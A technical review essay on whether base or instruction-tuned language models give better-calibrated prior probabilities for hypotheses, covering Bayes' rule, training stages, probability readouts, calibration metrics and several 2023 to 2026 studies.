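# Base and instruction-tuned language models as sources of prior probabilities for hypotheses

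## Priors over theories and the two kinds of model

A language model is a program that uses the preceding text to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train these models on much of the scientific literature, so researchers have begun asking them how likely a hypothesis is before anyone runs the experiment. The models' answers could serve as *priors*. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Automated research systems need priors to decide which experiments to fund, and the "Scientist AI" proposal, a design for an AI that explains the world without acting in it, needs a prior over whole theories.

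Most models exist in two versions, though. A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token. An *instruction-tuned model*, or tuned model for short, has been trained further to answer requests as an assistant. The two versions can give quite different probabilities for the same hypothesis.

### Bayes' rule and what it asks of a prior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior with evidence. For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$, its odds form is

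$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Suppose a drug slows a disease, and biologists think it either blocks a receptor or calms inflammation. They start with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the receptor hypothesis. Then an experiment gives a result that is eight times as likely if the drug blocks the receptor as if it calms inflammation. The posterior odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so if these are the only two explanations, the receptor hypothesis now has a probability of two thirds.

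A usable prior must give the true theory a probability above zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. A researcher who asks a language model for a list of candidate explanations can rule out the true theory without noticing, since any theory missing from the list is implicitly given a probability of zero. Reserving some probability for "something else" helps a little, but an unnamed theory makes no definite predictions, so it has no definite likelihood to use in Bayes' rule.

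The prior also has to rank the candidates sensibly, or the researcher spends the first year on the wrong ones. And the probabilities have to be roughly the right size, although a few observations can correct a mild error. If the biologists had started from odds of 1 to 4,000, a thousand times too low, they would have needed about ten extra independent observations, each favouring the receptor two to one, to make up the error ($2^{10}=1024$).

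Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method: someone chooses which features of a situation to keep, then applies a rule that turns them into a number. For example, doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have reached another figure. On this view, a language model's probability is the output of a method that includes the checkpoint (the saved version of the model at some stage of training), the wording of the question, and the way the number is extracted.

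### What each stage of training teaches

In *pretraining*, developers train the model on a very large body of text, mostly web pages but also textbooks, papers and code, by adjusting it to give more probability to each token that comes next. The penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If "yes" follows a certain context 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards frequencies, but only frequencies in text. The resulting model continues documents. It may follow a question with more questions, since its training data may contain lists of them, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out.

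*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model with the same penalty on different text. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, mark off the two parts with special tokens, and count the penalty only on the response. In one such pair, the instruction is to explain university-level statistics as if to a child, and the response begins with a bag of coloured candies. The model learns to write what the demonstrator would have written.

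*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. Training widens the gap between the log-probability of the preferred response and that of the rejected one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use similar judgements to train a separate reward model that predicts what people prefer. They then have the language model write answers and strengthen the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones. Both methods train the model to output answers that people like, but the judgements don't record how often an answer should appear.

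*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, applied it to rival research ideas. The model was given a research goal and two methods and was asked to pick the one that scored higher on a benchmark. It gained 3 points for a correct pick and lost 3 for a wrong one, and it gained or lost one more point depending on the format of its answer. They also trained a version by SFT on the bare label, with the usual $-\log p$ penalty. The two training methods favor different answers when the outcome is uncertain. If the first idea wins in 70% of such cases, the average SFT penalty is lowest when the model gives that idea a probability of 0.7, whereas the average reward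 is highest when the model picks it every time.

Developers commonly run SFT first, then preference training, then RLVR, but they can skip steps. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) applied RLVR directly to a base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, and the resulting model scored 88.2 on a test of following checkable instructions. A model that had gone through SFT and DPO before RLVR scored 92.2. Tuned models can therefore have very different training histories, and a result about one may not apply to another.

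### The probability of writing and the probability of truth

Even a perfect base model would only give the probability that someone writes a sentence, not the probability that the sentence is true. For example, few people write that spoons are smaller than houses, which is true, while many repeat the false claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, use this point to criticize researchers who test base models on reasoning. They argue that better training data would not remove the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. A book may print a question, then an incorrect answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong option followed by "The answer is incorrect because..." is therefore working as it was trained to. They found passages of this kind in an open pretraining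 corpus, including one showing how a student might get a Bayesian inference problem wrong. They consider a base model's correct answers incidental to what it was optimized for. It is fairer to test a tuned model on reasoning, because its training data always shows a successful response after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

This seems right as a point about training objectives, but incidental success can still be frequent and regular. In an answer key, the likely continuation is mostly the true one, and only experiments can show how closely a base model's probabilities follow the truth in such contexts. The argument also doesn't show that the tuned model is a better source of *probabilities*. Chan and colleagues defend its use for answering questions, and a thousand demonstrations of correct answers contain very little information about how confident to be.

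### Four ways to read off a number

There are four readings in common use, and they can disagree for one and the same model.

The first is the log-probability of a text. The model gives each token a probability in light of the ones before it, and the probability that a text $y$, made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, follows a prompt $x$ is the product

$$P(y\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\times P(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times P(y_T\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{T-1})$$

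whose logarithm is a sum over tokens. Take a sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of a quarter. Its total probability is about one in a trillion, even if the sentence states a plain fact, and a wordier version of the same fact comes out lower still. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gets rid of most of the effect of length and gives back a quarter, which is not the probability of the fact either. The reading makes more sense as a comparison between two texts that differ only in the finding they report.

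A second method turns the hypothesis into a question with labelled options and reads the *token probability* of each label. If the model gives "A" (true) 0.42 and "B" (false) 0.18, with the other 0.40 spread over tokens that don't answer the question, rescaling the two labels to sum to one gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.70. Rescaling is itself a choice, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that such choices, such as which tokens count as the answer, affect the result.

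One can also ask the model for a probability and get a written answer such as "70%". This is a *stated probability*. It works on nearly any question and needs no access to the model's internals, but it changes with the wording of the prompt. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, it also conflates whether the model has some internal measure of its uncertainty with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

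The last reading is a *sampled frequency*. If a researcher asks the model the same question a hundred times and gets "true" seventy times, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of almost five percentage points. This method works poorly for improbable theories. A theory that the model would name once in a thousand answers has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a hundred, in which case using the sampled frequency as the prior would give it a probability of zero.

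*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's token probabilities before sampling. When the temperature is 1 and the answer is a single token, sampled frequencies converge on the token probabilities. At 0.5, a split of 0.70 to 0.30 becomes roughly 0.84 to 0.16, and at zero the model always gives the likelier answer. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer token is close to certain once the reasoning has ended in "so the hypothesis is true". Any doubt lies in which line of reasoning the model happens to produce, and one has to sample many times to see it.

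### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Of a hundred hypotheses given a probability of 0.6, about sixty should be true. Höltgen defines calibration more broadly, as the probabilities in any set of predictions adding up to the number of events that occur. Under both definitions, calibrated forecasts show how many of the hypotheses are true, but not which ones. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones, however large or small the probabilities are.

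The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts $N$ forecasts into $M$ bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that proved correct, and averages the gaps, weighting by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each forecast $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

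$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Ten forecasts can show how much these differ. Suppose seven of ten hypotheses are true. Anna knows only that about 70% of hypotheses in this field are true, so she gives each one a probability of 0.7. Bruno knows the field and gives 0.9 to each of the seven true hypotheses and 0.4 to each of the three false ones.

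| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Bruno | 0.9 for the seven true, 0.4 for the three false | 0.19 | 0.055 | 1 |

Anna's probabilities are perfectly calibrated but useless as priors, because they give every hypothesis the same starting odds in Bayes' rule and only the evidence can then distinguish them. Bruno's are too low for the true hypotheses and too high for the false ones, but anyone choosing an experiment would use his because they rank the hypotheses. Bruno also gets the better Brier score, which depends on ranking as well as the size of the probabilities. ECE doesn't depend on ranking, and its value changes with where one draws the bins.

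Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less useful than calibration for deployed systems, because users need to know what a confidence of 0.9 means. It is less clear that calibration matters more for a prior. With enough hypotheses whose answers are known, a researcher can calibrate correctly ordered numbers by rescaling them, but rescaling cannot produce a ranking from Anna's constant 0.7.

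Both properties describe large sets of forecasts, so they are hard to apply to a handful of grand theories. Nobody can check whether a model's probability of 0.2 for one particular theory of dark matter was calibrated. Experimenters therefore test models on hundreds of small questions with known answers and hope that the performance carries over. None of these scores shows whether a theory is missing, because each is computed only over the hypotheses listed.

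### What is available in 2026, and what "base" means

Laboratories publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which documented a loss of calibration after tuning, was an earlier exception. The measurements therefore have to come from outsiders, who depend on what the laboratories make available.

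Developers that release their models' weights give the most access. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, publishes DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base alongside the tuned DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and anyone with enough hardware can take all four readings from both. OpenAI used to offer base models through its paid text-completion interface. After announcing that it had no plans to release new models on that interface, it replaced the original GPT-3 base models with babbage-002 and davinci-002 at the start of 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave both a shutdown date of 28 September 2026, and by November OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns.

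Token probabilities are becoming unavailable from closed models too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that 3.X models no longer return them.

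Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for running code written for OpenAI's models on Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns that field empty. On Claude 4.7 and later, it also rejects temperatures below 1, but this matters little here because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second setting, fixed at 0.99, is more of a problem because it cuts off the least likely tokens before sampling, so some rare answers may never appear, however many samples are drawn. For several of the leading closed models, then, researchers can get only stated probabilities and sampled frequencies, and only from the tuned version.

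An open-weights model labelled "base" may already have been trained on instruction data. Many developers now put a stage called *midtraining* between pretraining and post-training (SFT and everything after it). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include text in instruction format. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include instruction data at this stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes coding models that are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens. The share of instruction data may be small, but 1% of 100 billion tokens is still a billion tokens of an assistant answering questions. *OctoThinker* (2025) used about that share, with 89 parts web text, 10 parts worked reasoning and 1 part instructions.

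Developers usually release the checkpoint saved after this stage under the name "base". Even specialists can find the labels confusing. A developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked the Qwen team at Alibaba about the card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which calls the model "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training".

The American company Arcee AI has been unusually open about instruction data in base models. Its *Trinity Large* states that most "base" releases include some, and the company released three checkpoints from one training run: a lightly tuned Preview, a Base after the full 17 trillion tokens, and a TrueBase from the 10-trillion mark with no instruction data. TrueBase is about as close to a pure base model as one can get at that size. It is a poor control for the ordinary Base, however, because Arcee AI saved it before annealing, the final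 phase in which developers lower the learning rate. Since the two checkpoints also differ by annealing and 7 trillion tokens of text, it is hard to tell from them how much a small amount of instruction data alters a model's probabilities. I would guess it alters them less than RLHF does, because in midtraining the model is still predicting text under the ordinary penalty.

Some papers instead use "base" for whatever model the researchers started with before their own training. The results table in Mule and colleagues has "Base" rows for Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are released assistants. Qwen3-8B scored 20% before the extra training and 77% after SFT. Random guessing would score 25%, because an answer counts only if the model picks correctly in both orders of presentation. The experiment did not include a base model in this report's sense, so the 20%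 is not evidence that base models are bad at judging rival ideas.

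## GPT-4 and open-weight models on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests are the main source of the belief that base models are calibrated and tuned models are not. These tests let a researcher compare the token probability of each lettered option with an answer key. Anthropic and OpenAI published the original evidence in 2022 and 2023, using models that are long out of date. A 2026 experiment found that tuning also made open-weight models less calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but another study found that tuning sometimes improves calibration on a different task.

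### Where the claim came from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four base models trained at Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question, listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". They then read the probability the model assigned to each letter. The questions came from BIG Bench, from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and from several smaller sets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. Calibration usually improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five example questions with their answers.

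Calibration depended heavily on the question format. If the prompt doesn't list the options first, the model's probability for the right answer is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other phrasing, so Kadavath and colleagues would not have expected those probabilities to be calibrated.

They also ran what they called a quick experiment on an RLHF version of the same models. Its probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 repaired most of the damage. At temperature $T$, each option's probability $p_i$ becomes

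$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.86. The options keep the same ranking by probability, so the model's top answer can't change. A single temperature worked on three different tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between the options' probabilities without changing their ranking.

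Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can fix. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this, reporting that a fitted temperature reduced the ECE of a DPO-trained model only from 0.195 to 0.113.

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took part of MMLU, sorted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D into bins, and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The base model's probabilities closely matched these shares, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE rose to 0.074.

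The average gap of 7 percentage points covers all four options, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it would for the favorite alone. Suppose a model gives its favorite option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and the favorite is right 70% of the time. The gap for the favorite is 0.27. The other three are each right 10% of the time on average, a gap of 0.09, so the average over all four is 0.135, half the gap for the favorite. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, it was overconfident in its preferred answers by about 15 points. Kadavath and colleagues calculated ECE from the top answer only, so their values are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

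Although tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less trustworthy, the same report shows that RLHF greatly improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses the truth over a popular error. The base model was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B and found that tuning generally worsened calibration in that model too, so the loss was not limited to Anthropic's and OpenAI's training methods.

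### Six open-weight pairs in 2026

These comparisons did not separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt format. Researchers usually test a base model on plain text and a tuned model inside its *chat template*, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The template alone might have made the tuned model's probabilities worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two effects. They tested the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They ran each tuned model twice, first on the base model's plain prompt and then inside the template.

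| | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, average accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Six models, average ECE | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Six models, average Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ECE | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B, accuracy | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ECE | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

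Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 0.131. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE, so it accounts for about a sixth of the total rise in ECE. All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated.

The loss of calibration from tuning varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B stayed fairly well calibrated. Gemma 3 4B, which had been about as well calibrated as Llama before tuning, became almost certain of all its answers. A model that is right 58% of the time and always completely sure has a gap of 0.42 between confidence and accuracy in its top answers, which is the value in the table. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but such a model would score only 0.21 on that measure, so the reported values appear to cover only the top answers. In each of the three families, the smaller model lost more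 calibration than the larger one.

Most of the accuracies in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of 285 questions, five from each subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of a few hundredths by chance, so the differences among the base models could easily be due to chance. A rise from 0.06 to 0.42 is too large for that.

The experiment gives no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the tuned models were more certain on the questions they got right. If they were, a temperature adjustment could recover useful probabilities. The tuned models put the right option first more often than the base models did. A researcher with a few hundred answered questions for fitting a temperature might reasonably start from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. The tuned Gemma 3 4B is harder to recommend because the temperature would have to stretch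 tiny differences between probabilities near 1.

### Which stage of training does the damage

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared only the first and last checkpoints, so their results can't show whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or the later training stages raised the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers who tested the stages separately disagree about which did.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that SFT generally made calibration worse. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early base model, separately on two instruction sets cut to the same size. Alpaca is a synthetic set that an OpenAI model expanded from 175 seed tasks, while volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant set. They made three passes through the data and measured calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Calibration suffered more with Alpaca and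 tended to worsen with each pass. On MMLU, however, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after the first pass and deteriorated only after that.

When the researchers applied RLHF to the model already trained on Alpaca, its expected calibration error hardly changed. They concluded that RLHF might not worsen calibration any further after supervised fine-tuning.

The RLHF result is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Their SFT experiments show that LoRA protects calibration, since additional passes with it often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. LoRA may therefore be the reason their RLHF run was harmless. The model was also small, and GPT-4 had ranked the training answers in place of people.

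*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the opposite in a comparison of three Mistral-7B checkpoints: the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two did better. The paper measures calibration over the meanings of whole answers, not over letters. It attributes the difference to DPO dropping the $-\log p$ penalty that pretraining and SFT share. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues also found that training SFT models further with RLHF or DPO tends to raise their stated confidence, and traced this to reward models that favor confident answers.

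The two sides may be describing different ways to lose calibration. The $-\log p$ penalty favors calibrated probabilities only while the model keeps seeing new examples. Alpaca gives one response per instruction, so by the third pass through the data the model can reduce its penalty by raising that response's probability, even if a dozen others would have been as good. This would explain why calibration worsened with repetition, and worsened more with the more uniform dataset. Preference training doesn't use this penalty, so it can cause overconfidence even with plentiful data. If so, preference training and RLVR are the more likely causes in models whose SFT data are large and varied. The Mistral comparison is the cleanest evidence for this, but it covers a single lineage.

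### A task where tuning sometimes helped

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found that tuning did not consistently worsen calibration. In intent classification, a voice assistant matches a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to one label from a fixed list. They measured calibration on 500 requests from the MASSIVE dataset, which has 60 labels. Among eight comparable pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the ECE in five and lowered it in three.

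| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both 2026 studies. Instruction tuning raised its ECE on MMLU from 0.066 to 0.118 with the plain prompt and to 0.167 with the template, but lowered it on voice requests. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the task and how each team obtained the probability.

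The way confidence was measured probably explains much of the difference in calibration between the base and tuned models. Ganesh and colleagues let the model write its label freely and took the probability of the whole text as its confidence. They call this an approximate measure, and it penalizes a model that divides its probability between different spellings of the same answer. A base model may split its probability between "alarm set", "alarm_set" and "Alarm set", so its measured confidence is low even if nearly all its probability is on the correct meaning. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B support this explanation. The base version was right 69% of the time, so overconfidence could have added at most 0.31 to its ECE. Since the ECE was 0.396, the model must have been underconfident on some requests. Tuning trains a model to use one form of answer, which can look like better calibration on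 this measure.

Whether tuning improved Qwen2.5-7B also depends on the score used. Its ECE fell by more than half, but its accuracy fell from 69% to 62% and its Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.153 to 0.160. Qwen2.5-3B is the better counterexample, because tuning improved its accuracy, ECE and Brier score together.

Pythia-1.4B, a base model that got 3% of the requests right, had the lowest ECE of all 41 models, at 0.032. It was well calibrated because it gave low probabilities to answers that were nearly always wrong, but it was no help in choosing a label.

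The study refutes the claim that tuning always harms calibration. It is weaker evidence about priors than the MMLU results, because how probable a hypothesis is doesn't depend on how it is spelled. However, spelling will affect the estimate if a researcher reads that probability from the log-probability of free text.

### Asking the model to state its confidence

If tuning distorts token probabilities, one can instead ask the model to state a probability. Tian and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. Because the closed models mostly didn't reveal token probabilities, they compared the stated probabilities with the share of ten sampled answers to each question that gave the most common answer. They asked either for a best guess and the chance that it was correct, or for four guesses with a probability for each, in which case they kept the highest.

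On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the ECE came out as follows.

| Model | Sampled frequency | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking the model for a number made little difference to calibration here unless the model first had to list alternatives. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

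Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence picks out the questions it got right. With four guesses on SciQ, the discrimination score (higher is better) barely moved for the GPT models, but it fell from 0.762 to 0.711 for Claude 2 and from 0.707 to 0.648 for Llama 2. Those two models' stated confidence was better calibrated but less useful for judging which answers to trust. All of these figures come from tuned models, so they don't show that a tuned model's stated probability beats a base model's token probability.

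The 2026 results are much less favorable to stated probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used MMLU, and asked each model about all four options in turn. They used three methods: reading the token probability of "true" after asking whether the option was correct, asking for a percentage, and asking for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

| Average ECE over six models | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
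|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The base models did better with every method, and in both kinds of model the token probability was much better calibrated than the stated numbers. Raising the temperature is unlikely to help with the phrases, because in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) models still used confident expressions more often than hedged ones at the maximum temperature.

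These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues partly because the models rated different sets of answers. In the 2023 tests, each model rated only its own best guess, and habitually saying "90%" adds little calibration error when most guesses are right. In the 2026 test, three of every four answers shown to the model were false, so the same habit would give an ECE of 0.65, and the tuned models came close to that. The models also differed, since the 2023 benefits were clearest in large closed models and mixed in Llama 2, while all six models in the 2026 table have open weights. The 2026 design is closer to how a prior is used, because the model has to rate every rival hypothesis and most of them are false.

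Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed the tuned models the same question and answer, with the answer placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for the token probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. The gaps were smaller for GPT-5.2, a closed model, at 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on mathematical problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options.

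They call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats its own answers as more credible because it assumes it would not have given an answer in which it had low confidence. In the main experiment, though, all four options were presented as the model's answers, and it would never have chosen most of them. An answer's place in the conversation was enough to make the model treat it as more credible. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that flatters its user.

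A scientist who types a hypothesis into the question has already put it in the user's message, where the model's confidence is less inflated. An automated research system is more likely to get inflated ratings, because the same model may propose a hypothesis in one turn and rate it in the next. Copying the hypothesis into a fresh user message takes little effort and should remove some of the inflation, but it would not produce a coherent prior. Exactly one of the four options was correct, so the models' confidence in them should have summed to 100%. When the answers were in the user's message, the sum averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, and in the assistant's turn it reached 315%.

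### Four options and an open set of theories

A multiple-choice question always includes the correct answer, but a list of theories may not include the true one. The model only has to weigh the listed options against one another, so its letter probabilities can be well calibrated even if it can't judge how plausible any option is on its own. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which corresponds to the probability a careful researcher reserves for theories nobody has thought of. On MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply and the calibration of that option became much worse. Even their 52-billion-parameter base model chose it too rarely, and showing the model twenty examples didn't help.

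Judging answers one at a time avoids the need for a list of options, and the largest base model did well at it. But Kadavath and colleagues built that test from one correct and one incorrect answer per question, so half of the statements were true. In an open field, the share of true hypotheses is unknown and probably far lower. The model was also overconfident near 0 and 1, which matters because most candidate theories deserve a probability close to 0.

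MMLU questions also have answers that experts already know, and much of the relevant knowledge is in the training text. When a base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer, the uncertainty reflects gaps in what the model has learned, whereas uncertainty about an unsolved problem in biology also reflects gaps in what experts know.

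## Calibration of whole answers rather than single tokens

Few scientific questions have a one-letter answer. Asked what causes a disease, a model may write "inflammation", "chronic inflammation" or "probably an overactive immune system", and these wordings may split the probability of a single hypothesis. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple therefore measured confidence in each meaning rather than each wording. They found that base models are well calibrated on this measure when they answer straight away, and explained why training on single tokens should have that effect.

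### Counting answers that mean the same thing

Nakkiran and colleagues put five example questions and answers in the prompt, then drew 50 answers to each new question at temperature 1. They grouped the answers by meaning, took the largest group's share as the model's confidence, and checked that group's answer against the answer key.

Suppose a model is asked 50 times which planet has the shortest day. Twenty answers read "Jupiter", nine read "It's Jupiter" and six read "Jupiter has the shortest day". Ten name Saturn and five name Mars. The most common wording makes up only 40% of the answers, but 35 of the 50 mean Jupiter, so the model's confidence is 0.70. Jupiter is correct, so this question counts as a success among those with a confidence of about 0.70.

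The researchers grouped answers to most of the mathematical problems by extracting the final answer and comparing strings. For trivia, a tuned model (Qwen3-14B) cut each answer down to its core and judged whether two answers were equivalent, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted as one. The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of expected calibration error that averages over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

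### Why predicting tokens should calibrate meanings

Pretraining does not separately reward calibration about meanings, but it can still produce it, because a systematic error in confidence would leave the training loss higher than it needs to be.

Take the questions on which a model's confidence is 0.70, and suppose its leading answer is right only 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 9/14, then rescale everything to sum to one. The leading group drops to 0.45 against 0.30 for the rest, which rescales to 0.60. Since the relative probabilities within the leading group stay the same, as do those among all the other answers, only the leading group's total affects the change in the average penalty. That part of the penalty falls from

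$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

to

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$$

This adjustment requires knowing only that confidence of 0.70 regularly goes with accuracy of 0.60, not which answers are wrong. If training had already found every simple way to lower the penalty, this miscalibration would not exist.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove one part of this argument. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the whole leading group of answers by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that group. They show that this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower the model's expected penalty. The theorem holds for any way of grouping the answers, and a more general version covers models that are only roughly calibrated. It implies that if the average calibration error is 0.05, an adjustment could lower the expected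 penalty by at least 0.005 per answer.

The researchers assume that pretraining finds this small improvement. More exactly, they assume that a base model finishes pretraining with no easily learned improvement left, both for text overall and for each kind of question they test. Earlier theoretical work partly supports this assumption by proving that minimizing the loss over a family of networks rules out improvements that somewhat smaller networks could represent.

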